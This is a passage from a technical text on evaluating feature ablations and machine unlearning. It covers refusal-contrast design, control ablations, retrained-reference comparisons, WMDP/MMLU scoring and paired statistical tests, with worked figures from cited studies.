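The two tests gave the same order in five of the eight combinations of model and layer, and the RAVEL scores in this table are only three points apart, so the reversal may be partly noise. Some disagreement is likely even without noise, because RAVEL replaces features and tests the model's answers, while TPP removes features and tests probes. SAEBench points out that changing a few important features can alter an answer even when many others carry the same concept, but zeroing features removes a concept only if the researchers have found all the features that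 carry it.

RAVEL scores also have to be read against a baseline. For one layer of GPT-2 small, the three autoencoders scored between 0.48 and 0.51, about what an intervention with no effect would get.

### Behaviors that are not classes

Refusing a request is a behavior, but a language model has no "refusal" class with its own logit. To study it with a contrast, researchers have to build the target and the comparison from sets of prompts:

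| Prompts | What to count | What a change would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | share refused | an effect on the target behavior |
| Harmless requests that resemble them | share refused | a general shift toward or away from refusing |
| Ordinary questions | share answered correctly | general damage |

The middle row is the hardest to write and the easiest to leave out. In their work on detecting harmful prompts, Nalagatla and colleagues included harmless phrases with violent wording, such as "kill a runaway process". Their detector distinguished harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 on eight models. When the harmless prompts had violent wording, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.95 on seven of the models and 0.79 on the eighth. A component may likewise appear more specific to harmful requests than it is if the comparison prompts are too easy to tell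 apart from them.

Even with lookalikes as the comparison class, a change in bias can look like a specific effect if the metric is a simple difference in drops. Suppose an ablation lowers refusals from 90 to 40 percent on harmful requests and from 30 to 2 percent on lookalikes. The drops are 50 and 28 points, a contrast of 22 points, but sensitivity (*d′*) is 1.8 before and after the ablation. The model still distinguishes the two kinds of request equally well and has only become less inclined to refuse.

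Zhu and colleagues used a simpler pair of tests when they steered models toward safer behavior. The target was HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the comparison was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with their autoencoder raised the HarmBench score from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered the MMLU score from 77.3 to 75.9. The small MMLU loss is good evidence against general damage. But exam questions don't resemble harmful requests, so the model could have started refusing many harmless requests without changing either score.

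A damaged model may also stop refusing because it no longer produces sensible text. *IWIBench* guards against a similar problem by counting a response as a success only if it meets one criterion for behavior and another for content. SAEBench's unlearning test instead uses only questions that the intact model answers correctly whatever the order of the options. This removes most lucky guesses, which could otherwise be mistaken for forgotten knowledge when the model no longer gets them right.

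When a behavior covers several tasks, the number of prompts per task affects the result. *IWIBench* has 192 target items for extracting structured data and only four for preferring certain terms. It gives each family of tasks equal weight, which keeps the extraction items from dominating the result but makes one terminology item count as much as 48 extraction items.

Researchers also use contrasts to choose what to edit. A good contrast at that stage doesn't guarantee a specific effect, so specificity should be judged by the contrast measured after the edit. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) ranks weights by a weighted difference between two upper bounds on how much an edit could disturb the network, one for each of two sets of prompts. It cautions that the actual disturbances can differ by more or less than the bounds do.

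### Control ablations

Removing almost any large set of components will hurt some classes more than others, so a contrast needs a control ablation. The usual control is a matched random set, as in the recall experiments. Nalagatla and colleagues add a control that keeps the size of the edit and changes only its pattern. In an image classifier, adding their pattern for a class made the network choose that class every time, while adding the same pattern with its signs shuffled never did, so the size of the edit alone can't explain the effect.

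*ClasSAE* shows how much can depend on the number of features. Its autoencoders learn from class labels during training, so that each feature comes with a list of classes it serves. The researchers trained a control, ClasSAE Shuffle, with randomly permuted labels. These are the TPP scores for the control, for one version with correct labels and for an ordinary autoencoder called BatchTopK:

| Autoencoder | 20 features | 200 features | 600 features |
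|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| ClasSAE Shuffle | 0.453 | 0.272 | 0.052 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 |

The control had the best score of all ten autoencoders when 20 features were removed, but it scored close to zero when 600 were removed, and ClasSAE Hard was first. Stępień and colleagues explain that their method spreads a class over more features, so removing 20 isn't enough. The control also matches BatchTopK almost exactly in every column, so permuting the labels apparently had little effect. Its high score at 20 features reflects the fact that ordinary autoencoders concentrate a class in fewer features.

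The most likely reason the ordinary scores collapse is that 600 features include many that other classes need, so accuracy falls about as much for the other probes as for the target. Confirming this would require a table of both falls, because the published scores give only the difference between them. Interpreting the score of 0.517 also requires both falls. Half of each probe's test images belong to its class, so a probe that ignores the image is right 50 percent of the time. A TPP above 0.5 is possible only if the target probes fell below 50 percent or the other probes improved.

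These results also qualify the objection about edit size. In a version of the test that weakens features by degrees, the autoencoder with the strongest edit (162.8) had a TPP of only 0.104, while ClasSAE Hard had the weakest edit (23.5) and a TPP of 0.469. A larger edit increases the difference between the target class and the others only as long as it harms the target class more.

A second control in *ClasSAE* shuffles the importance scores. The researchers weakened each feature in proportion to its score for the target class, then repeated the edit with the scores randomly reassigned among the same features. They used one joint classifier for all the classes instead of separate probes, which brings back the competition between labels. The table gives the fall in accuracy on the target class with the real scores minus the fall with the shuffled ones, and the fall for the remaining classes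 with the real scores, both in points:

| Autoencoder | Real minus shuffled | Fall for other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ClasSAE Hard | 81.6 | 1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 17.0 | 3.4 |
| BatchTopK | −28.4 | 7.5 |
| Matryoshka | 0.0 | 42.1 |

For ClasSAE Hard, it matters a great deal which features get the strongest edit. For BatchTopK, the shuffled scores damaged the target more than the real ones did. The zero for Matryoshka could mean that neither edit affected the target or that both destroyed it. Both probably destroyed it, since the other classes lost 42 points.

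This control tests the ranking of features within a set but doesn't test whether the set was well chosen. JumpReLU's low value, for example, could occur with a well-chosen set whose members are interchangeable. Only a comparison with random sets can show whether the set is special.

### Replacement values and compensation

The value that replaces a component's output can itself cause damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish *deletion*, the loss of information about the input, from *spoofing*, the insertion of misleading information. For instance, replacing the output with zero might make later layers treat a photograph of a cat as a photograph of something else. Li and Janson prove that no replacement independent of the input does less damage on average than the constant chosen by optimal ablation, so any extra damage from another such replacement must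 be spoofing.

They measured both effects in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must identify which of two people receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured by these two common methods came from spoofing.

A contrast removes spoofing only if the spoofing affects the target and the other classes equally, which it won't if the replacement resembles evidence for a particular class. The replacement constant should therefore be computed from images of all the classes. A mean over cat photographs alone may carry the information "cat", so the network could still recognize cats after the ablation, and the contrast would be too small. Zero is a more natural choice for the features of a sparse autoencoder, since most of them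 are inactive on any given input.

Other components can also make up for the loss. SAEBench describes one form of this, called feature absorption. A feature for words that start with "S" might respond to 95 percent of such words and miss the rest because more specific features respond to those instead. Ablating the main feature doesn't affect the missed words, so the contrast is too small even though the feature is entirely specific.

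Ablating larger sets of features partly solves this problem, which is one reason to report TPP for several set sizes. But TPP can detect backup evidence only if it is already present in the layer under study. When the model runs, later components may also compensate, as attention heads sometimes do, and no test on stored activations can show this. To measure it, researchers have to run the rest of the model and compare the contrast in its final outputs with the contrast in the probes.

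## Retained classes and the retrained reference in unlearning

Unlearning papers usually compare forget accuracy, which is recall on the forgotten data, with retain accuracy, which is the average over everything else. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) gives the usual definitions and computes each score separately on training and test images.

Neither forget accuracy nor retain accuracy means much alone. A forget accuracy near zero shows that the network no longer gives the forgotten images their label, but a network that had become inaccurate on every class would also score near zero. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) used SalUn to remove ten classes of CIFAR-100. Test accuracy fell from 74.9 to 3.7 percent on those classes, but it also fell from 75.8 to 17.3 percent on the other 90. A high retain accuracy rules out a drop that large across the retained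 classes, but one or two of them could still be severely damaged.

### How far one neighbor can fall

Removing one class from CIFAR-100 leaves 99 retained classes. If only one of these gets worse, its accuracy must fall by 99 points to lower the average by one point. Most classes start well below 99 percent, so accuracy on one of them could fall to zero and retain accuracy would still drop by less than a point. With the nine retained classes of CIFAR-10, a loss of 9 points in one class lowers the average by one point.

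Small gains in other classes can cancel a neighboring class's loss. In the BiasShift experiment on CIFAR-100, retain accuracy rose by 0.07 points. A gain of that size would offset a loss of 7 points in one neighboring class.

Combining the scores doesn't help. Kim and colleagues multiply four factors, each of which is one minus the gap between the unlearned and retrained models on one of the four accuracies, so a perfect match scores 1. If a neighboring class lost 40 points on both training and test images and nothing else differed, the product would still be 0.992.

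### Deleting half of the couches

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, measured how much damage these averages can hide. They took CIFAR-100 and a 56-layer network, ResNet-56, and deleted half of the training images of "couch". The other half stayed, so a network retrained without the deleted images still recognizes couches, only less well. They compared seven unlearning methods with such retrained networks and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of them:

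| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches (test) | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.0 | 95.2 | 58.6 | 67.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images and applies that change directly. Its overall test accuracy is 0.6 points below the retrained reference's, but its accuracy on new couch images is 17.6 points below. The couch class accounts for 0.18 of the 0.6 points.

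The training images show the same pattern. The retain set holds 49,750 images, 250 of them couches. Influence unlearning classifies about 63 fewer of those couches correctly than the retrained networks do. Its accuracy on the whole retain set is 99.6 percent, against 99.9 for the retrained networks, which implies about 150 fewer correct images in all. Couches therefore make up half a percent of the retained images but account for roughly two fifths of the drop in correct images. Dolgova and Stich also averaged each method's distance from the reference over four standard scores. Influence unlearning came second of the seven methods on that average, but sixth when they averaged over the three couch accuracies instead.

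The couch columns also show what went wrong. Retrained networks have memorized the retained couches and treat the deleted ones much like new ones. Influence unlearning scored almost the same on deleted and retained couches, so it barely distinguished between them. Gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the error on the deleted images, left the network slightly worse on the retained couches than on the deleted ones.

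Dolgova and Stich derive the reason for a simple case, gradient ascent in linear regression with one deleted example. Write *f* for the feature vector of the deleted example and *x* for that of a retained one. To a good approximation with a large training set,

extra squared error on the retained example = constant × (x · f)²

where *x · f* is the overlap between the two vectors, and the constant doesn't depend on the retained example. Each step moves the weights along *f*, so it changes the prediction for another example only as far as that example shares the same features. If all feature vectors have the same length, an example with a similarity of 0.8 to the deleted one suffers four times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.4.

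Deep networks aren't linear, but the experiments found the same kind of damage in them. The gap to the retrained networks was larger for images more similar to the deleted ones, in both the training and test sets. When Dolgova and Stich removed the digit 9 from MNIST, the digits with features closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy. They report the same pattern for five other CIFAR-100 classes and for a transformer trained on photographs of house numbers.

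Many methods try to repair the damage by training further on the retained images. Dolgova and Stich prove that, for an idealized linear model that unlearns with random labels, this restores agreement with a retrained model on the retained images, but not in general on new images that resemble the deleted ones. Retain accuracy on training images can therefore look perfect while performance on images similar to the forgotten ones is still damaged, so retain accuracy on test images is more reliable.

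### The target for forget accuracy

Tables in unlearning papers often mark forget accuracy with a downward arrow to show that lower is better. This causes no problem when a whole class is deleted, because the retrained model scores zero, the lowest possible score. In the couch experiment, where only some of the couch images were deleted, the retrained networks recognized 47.4 percent of the deleted images because they had learned what couches look like from the remaining ones. When Dolgova and Stich deleted 90 percent of the couches, the retrained networks recognized 17.2 percent of the deleted images.

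A forget accuracy below the retrained value means the network does worse on the deleted images than it would have if it had never seen them. The person who asked for deletion didn't want this, and it may help an attacker work out which images the operator deleted.

Among three variants of Local Teacher Distillation, the paper's own method, the one with the lowest forget accuracy is also the furthest from the retrained reference on that metric. The method trains a small network on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones, then uses that network's predictions as training targets for the deleted images. This gave a forget accuracy of 53.4 percent, 6 points above the reference. Training the small network on random retained images gave 20.0 percent, and training it on the least similar ones gave 15.9 percent. Overall test accuracy was between 70.5 and 70.8 percent in all three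 variants.

In the 90 percent experiment, Local Teacher Distillation had a forget accuracy of 11.4 percent. The paper presents this low score as more effective removal, but it is 5.8 points too low by the paper's own standard.

A method can also come close to the target and still fail on the retained images of the same class. In the 90 percent experiment, influence unlearning scored 19.2 percent, within 2 points of the target, though its score varied a lot between runs. But it recognized only 17.6 percent of the 50 couches that remained in the training set, compared with 98.8 percent for the retrained networks. That difference is about 41 images, which lowers retain accuracy by 0.08 points.

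Outside an experiment, there is usually no retrained network to compare against. A partial substitute is to compare the unlearned network's accuracy on the deleted images with its accuracy on new images of the same class. If the deleted images are a random sample of the class, a retrained network should do about equally well on both, since it has seen neither. The retrained networks did, scoring 47.4 and 49.6 percent with half the couch images deleted, and 17.2 and 17.8 percent with 90 percent deleted. With half deleted, influence unlearning fails this check by 39 points and Local Teacher Distillation by 10. However, a network that no longer recognizes the class at all would pass, so the check is useful only alongside the class's test accuracy.

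### Damage near the boundary

Ha and colleagues wanted to measure damage near a forgotten class without using any retained images. They alter each forgotten image slightly, in the direction that most increases the original network's error, which pushes it toward or across the boundary with another class. They then compare two sets of probabilities on the altered image. One set comes from the unlearned network. The other comes from the original network, with the forgotten class's probability set to zero and the rest scaled up to add to one. If the original network gave 60 percent to the forgotten class, 30 to "dog" and 10 to "fox", the comparison values are 0, 75 and 25. Their score, called OU@ε, is the average divergence between the two sets, where ε is the largest change allowed to a pixel:

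OU@ε = average of D(original probabilities without the forgotten class, unlearned probabilities)

OU@ε is zero when the unlearned network behaves like the original with the forgotten class's label removed. A very large negative bias against that class would therefore give a perfect score without changing the features. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored 0.238, worse than seven of the nine existing unlearning methods in the comparison. A high OU@ε shows that the network's behavior near the boundary changed, but retraining may have produced the same change.

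A second measurement in the same paper is easier to interpret. Ha and colleagues averaged the original network's features over the forgotten class and ranked the retained test images by their distance from that average. They then computed accuracy on the closest 2, 5 and 10 percent. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with one class removed, averaged over three runs:

| Model | All retained images | Closest 2% | Closest 5% | Closest 10% |
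|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 57.78 | 71.78 | 77.56 |
| Retrained | 94.71 | 81.11 | 81.56 | 84.11 |
| SalUn | 89.09 | 63.89 | 69.33 | 73.22 |
| DELETE | 94.03 | 74.44 | 76.67 | 78.78 |
| Spotter | 94.00 | 77.22 | 78.67 | 80.56 |

DELETE trains the network toward the original probabilities with the forgotten class removed. Spotter, the paper's own method, also does this on altered images and scatters the forgotten class's features.

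Retraining raises accuracy on the 2 percent of images closest to the forgotten class by 23 points. Many of these images were probably so close to that class that the original network mislabeled them as members of it, and a network without that label can classify them correctly. SalUn raised accuracy on the same images by 6 points over the original network but fell 17 points short of the retrained one, so whether it seems to help or hurt depends on the baseline.

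The table also shows roughly where the damage is. DELETE's retain accuracy is 0.68 points below the retrained model's. On the tenth of the images closest to the removed class, the gap is 5.33 points. That tenth contributes 0.53 points to the overall gap, or nearly four fifths of it. For SalUn the share is about one fifth, because it damaged the network more widely. Retain accuracy would correctly rank DELETE far above SalUn, but it wouldn't show that DELETE's remaining errors are concentrated around the class it removed.

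### Should the retrained model be the standard?

Ha and colleagues reject retraining as the standard for the requests they have in mind, so they don't regard the retrained model's poor OU@ε as a defect in the score. For example, an operator who has to stop a face-recognition system from identifying someone needs it to lose that ability and not easily relearn it, while everything else works as before.

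Retraining doesn't guarantee that. One of their attacks averages the features of five forgotten images and replaces the forgotten class's weights in the final layer with that average. On CIFAR-10, this restored 58.7 percent accuracy on the forgotten class even in a model retrained without it. Spotter, with its stronger setting for scattering features, held the figure to 0.24 percent.

The right reference depends on the claim. If a paper claims to have removed the influence of certain records, its model should match one trained without them. If it claims to have removed an ability, the retrained model may be too lenient a standard. Even then, the retrained model is useful for judging collateral damage, because it shows how accurate a network can be on the nearest retained images once the forgotten label is removed.

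### Matching outputs but not features

*Erased, but Not Gone* argues that matching outputs is too weak a standard even for deletion. It compares unlearned networks with ten retrained ones on CIFAR-10, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures whether the same pairs of images have similar features in both networks, and equals 1 if the pattern of similarities is identical. The table also includes the success rate of a membership inference attack, which uses a network's outputs to predict whether an image was in the training data.

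| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Membership attack | CKA with retrained, forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.35 | 81.1 | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0.00 | 98.74 | 26.3 | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 98.98 | 40.2 | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 97.87 | 4.2 | 0.087 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 97.39 | 4.9 | 0.603 |
| POUR-P | 0.00 | 98.36 | 10.8 | 0.627 |

All four unlearned networks are close to the retrained reference in forget and retain accuracy, but not in their features. Pairs of retrained models had a CKA between about 0.78 and 0.84 on the forgotten images, and all seven unlearning methods in the study fell below that range. SCRUB's features were less similar to the retrained models' features than the original network's were, although a linear probe recovers the class about equally well from SCRUB and from a retrained model.

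The paper proves that even identical outputs wouldn't guarantee matching features. A network's final layer can be insensitive to some directions in the features, so adding a fixed vector in such a direction to the features of every forgotten image changes those features without changing any output.

However, the outputs here were far from identical. The membership attack values range from 4.2 to 40.2, compared with 26.3 for the retrained model. The paper treats low values as good, but the values for Amnesiac and SSD are too low compared with the retrained model's, just as a forget accuracy can be. Part of the mismatch was therefore already visible in output measures other than the two accuracies.

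A network's features can also differ from the retrained ones without any leftover knowledge of the forgotten class. The paper tested for such knowledge by training the networks further on five forgotten images and counting the epochs until accuracy on the forgotten class reached 90 percent. Seven of the ten retrained models reached it, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD needed only 25 to 35 and kept more of its accuracy on the other classes, which suggests that it had retained some knowledge of the forgotten class. Amnesiac, whose CKA was by far the lowest of the four, never reached 90 percent in three attempts. Its features probably differ from the retrained ones because the method scrambled them, not because it retained knowledge of the class.

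The range for retrained models may also be too narrow. All these networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which would make retrained models more alike than if each had started from different random weights.

On a larger scale, Kim and colleagues removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found that the features of every unlearned network were closer to the original's than to a retrained network's. This is suggestive, but we should expect some extra similarity to the original even from a good method, because an edited network starts from the original's weights and the retrained one starts from scratch. Their comparison of editing the whole network with editing only its final layer is stronger evidence. The two gave similar features and similar scores on the accuracy-based product, so the methods had mostly changed the final layer. Kim and colleagues also point out that removing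 randomly chosen classes is an easy test, because similar classes remain and the same features are still useful for them. They propose removing the classes most similar to a second task, such as telling bird species apart, so that retraining itself has to change the features that matter for that task.

The argument for requiring a match in both outputs and features is strongest when outsiders can inspect or retrain the network, as with models whose weights are public. Auditors who check a deletion request may have the same access. If users see only labels, a difference in features that never affects an output does them no harm. Another objection is the compute that retraining requires. Ten retrained models took about one GPU-hour in total on CIFAR-10, but the paper acknowledges that retraining a large foundation model may take too much compute to be practical. The earlier objection from Goel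 and colleagues, that different training procedures give different models from the same data, also applies. Using a range of retrained models accounts only for variation within one procedure.

Tests of features, like probes, are needed only to support a claim that information is gone. Even then, a mismatch is a reason to try relearning and does not settle the claim by itself.

### Multiple-choice scores in language models

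For language models, the two scores often come from two multiple-choice benchmarks. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and MMLU covers 57 general subjects. A successful method is supposed to lower accuracy on WMDP and preserve it on MMLU. Both benchmarks offer four options per question, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent.

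Raw percentages therefore understate a loss. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, the share it knows is

share known = (score − 25) / 75

When accuracy falls from 65 to 40 percent, it loses less than two fifths of its value. Under this formula, the share of known answers falls from 53 to 20 percent, a loss of more than three fifths. A score of 10 percent would be a worse result than 25 percent, because a model can't avoid the correct option that consistently without information about which one it is.

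Chance-level accuracy doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. A model that knows every answer but always responds "A" scores about 25 percent if the correct answers are spread evenly across four options. This is output bias toward a letter instead of a class. Changing the order of the options and counting how often the model picks each letter would expose it. SAEBench, from 2025, uses only questions that the intact model gets right in every order, so its accuracy starts at 100 percent, while the guessing level stays at 25 percent.

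Whether 25 percent is the right target depends on the goal, as it did for images. A model trained without any hazardous texts would still answer some questions correctly from ordinary biology, much as the retrained networks recognized couches without having trained on any. Its score would be above 25 percent, but nobody can know how far above without training it. If the unwanted data entered only during fine-tuning, *Erased, but Not Gone* suggests building the reference by repeating the fine-tuning from the released base model without those data, which takes less compute than retraining from scratch. This doesn't work for data from the original training run, or for a "concept" that doesn't correspond to a definite set of texts.

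For safety, a developer may want the score at chance anyway and accept that the model loses some legitimate biology knowledge. The score should then stay at chance after attempts to restore it. Ha and colleagues cite attacks on language models in which a few forgotten prompts brought back banned content.

Average MMLU accuracy barely reflects how much legitimate biology the model loses. If all 57 subjects count equally and virology falls from 65 percent to chance, the average drops by only 0.7 points. An evaluator could easily mistake that for noise, even though the model has lost all its measurable knowledge of the harmless subject closest to the hazardous one.

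A method that erased all of a model's biology knowledge could still meet SAEBench's strict requirement that accuracy on other exam questions stay above 99 percent, because those questions are unrelated to biology. A better control would be harmless questions about the same organisms and techniques, reported separately from the general average. As in *IWIBench* (2026), the count should include only questions the model answered correctly before the edit.

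The intact model must also score well above chance on the harmless questions, or a large loss cannot show up. A model that starts at 30 percent on a difficult virology exam can lose only 5 points before it reaches chance, at 25 percent. The comparison is fairer when the intact model scores about as well on the harmless questions as on the hazardous ones. If the hazardous score then falls from 65 to 30 percent and the harmless score from 65 to 32, the method has removed knowledge of biology in general, regardless of how the average over 57 subjects changed.

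## Sampling error, pairing and selection

A metric that suits a claim can still mislead if it is computed from few images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and Bau and colleagues tested on 100 scene images per class. An image network gives the same label each time it processes the same image, so repeating an ablation doesn't reveal noise. The uncertainty comes from which images happen to be in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar items and calculates how much a score would vary from draw to draw.

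### The standard error of recall

The standard error is the standard deviation of a score over such draws. For a recall of *R* on *n* images,

standard error = √(R(1 − R) / n)

In percentage points, this gives:

| Images of the class | Recall 50% | Recall 80% | Recall 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the network in the worked example, which recognizes 80 of 100 target images, the interval runs from 72 to 88 percent.

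Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that these intervals are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 items, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula also fails when recall is zero, because the standard error is then also zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0 to 3.7 percent when a network recognizes none of 100 images. A network with a forget accuracy of 0.00 on one CIFAR-100 class could therefore still recognize one new image in 30.

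### Comparing the same images before and after

Suppose an ablation lowers recall on 100 images from 60 to 50 percent. If the two scores came from different images, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.9² + 5.0²), or 7.0 points, and a 10-point drop could easily be noise. But researchers normally score the same images twice. Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the drop. It depends only on the images lost (right before, wrong after) and gained (wrong before, right after):

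paired standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n

If the ablated network loses 12 correct images and gains 2, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 3.6 points. If it loses 30 and gains 20, the standard error is 7.0 points, the same as for two separate sets of images. The ablated network would be expected to lose 30 and gain 20 if its correct answers were independent of the intact network's, since it would then lose half of the 60 images the intact network got right and gain half of the other 40. Pairing reduces the noise only if the ablation leaves the results for most images unchanged.

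McNemar's test uses the same two counts. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), Dietterich found it preferable to a test that treats the two accuracies as separate proportions. The null hypothesis is that an image whose result changes is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin flip. The exact *p*-value is twice the probability of a split at least as lopsided in the observed direction. For 12 lost and 2 gained, we need the probability of at most 2 heads in 14 flips:

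p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 16,384 = 0.013

For 30 lost and 20 gained, *p* is 0.20. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same test for matched pairs and points out that the pairs that agree do not affect its result.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too conservative. At a 5 percent threshold, its false positive rate barely exceeded 3 percent even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. Its false positive rate stayed below 5 percent in all 9,595 scenarios tested.

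*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the mid-*p* test for small samples, together with the Bonett-Price interval for the size of the difference. This interval adds one to each of the two counts and two to the number of images before applying the paired formula.

| Lost | Gained | Drop | Exact *p* | Mid-*p* | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
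| 12 | 2 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 2.4 to 17.3 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −3.9 to 23.5 |

Even in the first row, the true drop could be as small as 2.4 points.

Papers should report both the number of images lost and the number gained, because readers can't calculate either from the drop alone. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) lists "fixes" and "breaks" separately when comparing two methods. The same drop can also reflect different effects. An ablation that loses 12 images and gains 2 has mostly removed something the class needed, while one that loses 30 and gains 20 has disturbed the class in both directions. If an ablation lost 20 and gained 20, recall wouldn't change.

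Some studies test an ablation only on images the intact network classified correctly. This forces the gained count to zero, so every random change counts as damage. In the second row, recall would fall from 100 to 50 percent on the 60 originally correct images, but only from 60 to 50 percent on all the images. McNemar's test isn't valid on images selected this way. A random-component control on the same images is still informative, because the selection affects the control too.

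Sampling answers from a language model adds another kind of noise, because the same model can be right on one run and wrong on the next. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Two runs of the intact model would then disagree on a third of them. Miller recommends averaging several answers per question or, where possible, scoring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

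### The most affected class

Zhou and colleagues summarize each unit by its "max class accuracy drop", the most that removing the unit lowers accuracy on any class. The largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, even when each estimate is unbiased.

Suppose an ablation changes the result for 5 percent of images at random, with losses and gains equally likely, so that no class has a true drop. In a class of 50 images, the measured drop has a standard deviation of √(0.05/50), or 3.2 points. Among 1,000 classes, about three would lose a net five images or more, and the largest drop would usually be 10 or 12 points. A paper could therefore report a double-digit loss for the "most affected" class even though the ablation had no specific effect on any class.

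Zhou and colleagues tested their scene networks on 365 classes with 200 images each. At the same assumed rate, the standard deviation is 1.6 points and the largest drop expected from chance is about 5 points. For chance alone to produce a largest drop of 10 points, nearly a quarter of all images would have to change between right and wrong. They found that more than half of the units, when removed, lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, which is therefore hard to attribute to noise. Their ImageNet networks had only 50 test images per class, so a drop of that size would be weak evidence of a real effect there.

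To control for the bias, they also ablated random directions in the same layer, each a mixture of many units, and again took the largest drop over all classes. Chance inflates this maximum too, but ablating real units still produced larger maximum drops. The slight gains elsewhere were in unrelated classes, as noise would produce.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same problem in tests of whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. They found that the largest deviation, the range and the variance across groups all overstate the true differences. When they divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into more and more groups, the overstatement grew. For the variance there is a simple correction:

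true variance ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

If the drops for 1,000 classes have a standard deviation of 4 points and noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.2, the real differences have a standard deviation of about √(16 − 10), or 2.4 points. This estimate is a better measure of how unevenly an ablation affects the classes than the largest drop.

### Choosing components and testing them

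The same bias arises when researchers rank components by their effect on the target. Suppose none of 512 units has a real effect on a class, but removing any one of them changes the results on a random 5 percent of the class's 100 test images. If these changes are independent between units, the 20 highest-ranked units would show an average drop of nearly 5 points. On new images, their average drop would be about zero.

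Neuroscientists call this "double dipping". Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warn in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) that using the same data to select and to test distorts the results and invalidates the statistics. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, compared two conditions with no true difference. Choosing the brain region from the same data used for the test made the difference look significant at *p* < 0.01, and using independent data removed the distortion.

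Selection can take less obvious forms than ranking. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall effect of a treatment on neurons, then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment. The initially quiet neurons now seem to become more active. Splitting classes by their measured recall before an ablation risks a similar spurious effect.

The remedy is to rank units on one set of images and test on another, as Bau and colleagues did with training and validation images. Researchers should also use the ranking images to choose how many units to remove. The drawback of training images is that a network often classifies nearly all of them correctly, and few may be close enough to the decision boundary for their classification to change. Researchers can instead rank on half of the held-out images, test on the other half, then swap the halves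 and average the two results.

Zhou and colleagues measured all their accuracy drops on validation images and don't describe using separate images to choose groups of units. Their average drop of 28 points for the five most important units is therefore probably somewhat too large. The drops for the random comparison groups don't have this bias, because nobody selected those groups for their effect.

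A held-out test corrects the size of the effect but doesn't show whether the ranking would pick the same components again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for circuits, sets of connections that carry out a task in a language model. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, repeated the whole search on each and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index:

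Jaccard index = number of shared components / number in either set

The circuits varied widely, partly because a connection's effect differs a lot between inputs. Two lists of 20 units that share 10 have a Jaccard index of 0.33. Two random lists from 512 units would share about one, so an overlap of 10 isn't due to chance, but half of each list is still unreliable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rephrasing the same prompts can also produce a substantially different circuit. Resampling one set of prompts can't reveal this variation.

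### Many units and many classes

Testing 512 units on 365 classes takes 186,880 comparisons, of which up to about 9,300 could be significant by chance at a threshold of 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon's brain scan because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. The paper repeats the demonstration on a language network with random weights, where some activity correlates "significantly" with whether a film review is positive.

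The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With McNemar's exact test, this determines the smallest loss that can count as significant, assuming that the ablation gains no images:

| Comparisons | Threshold | Images lost | Drop with 50 images | Drop with 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
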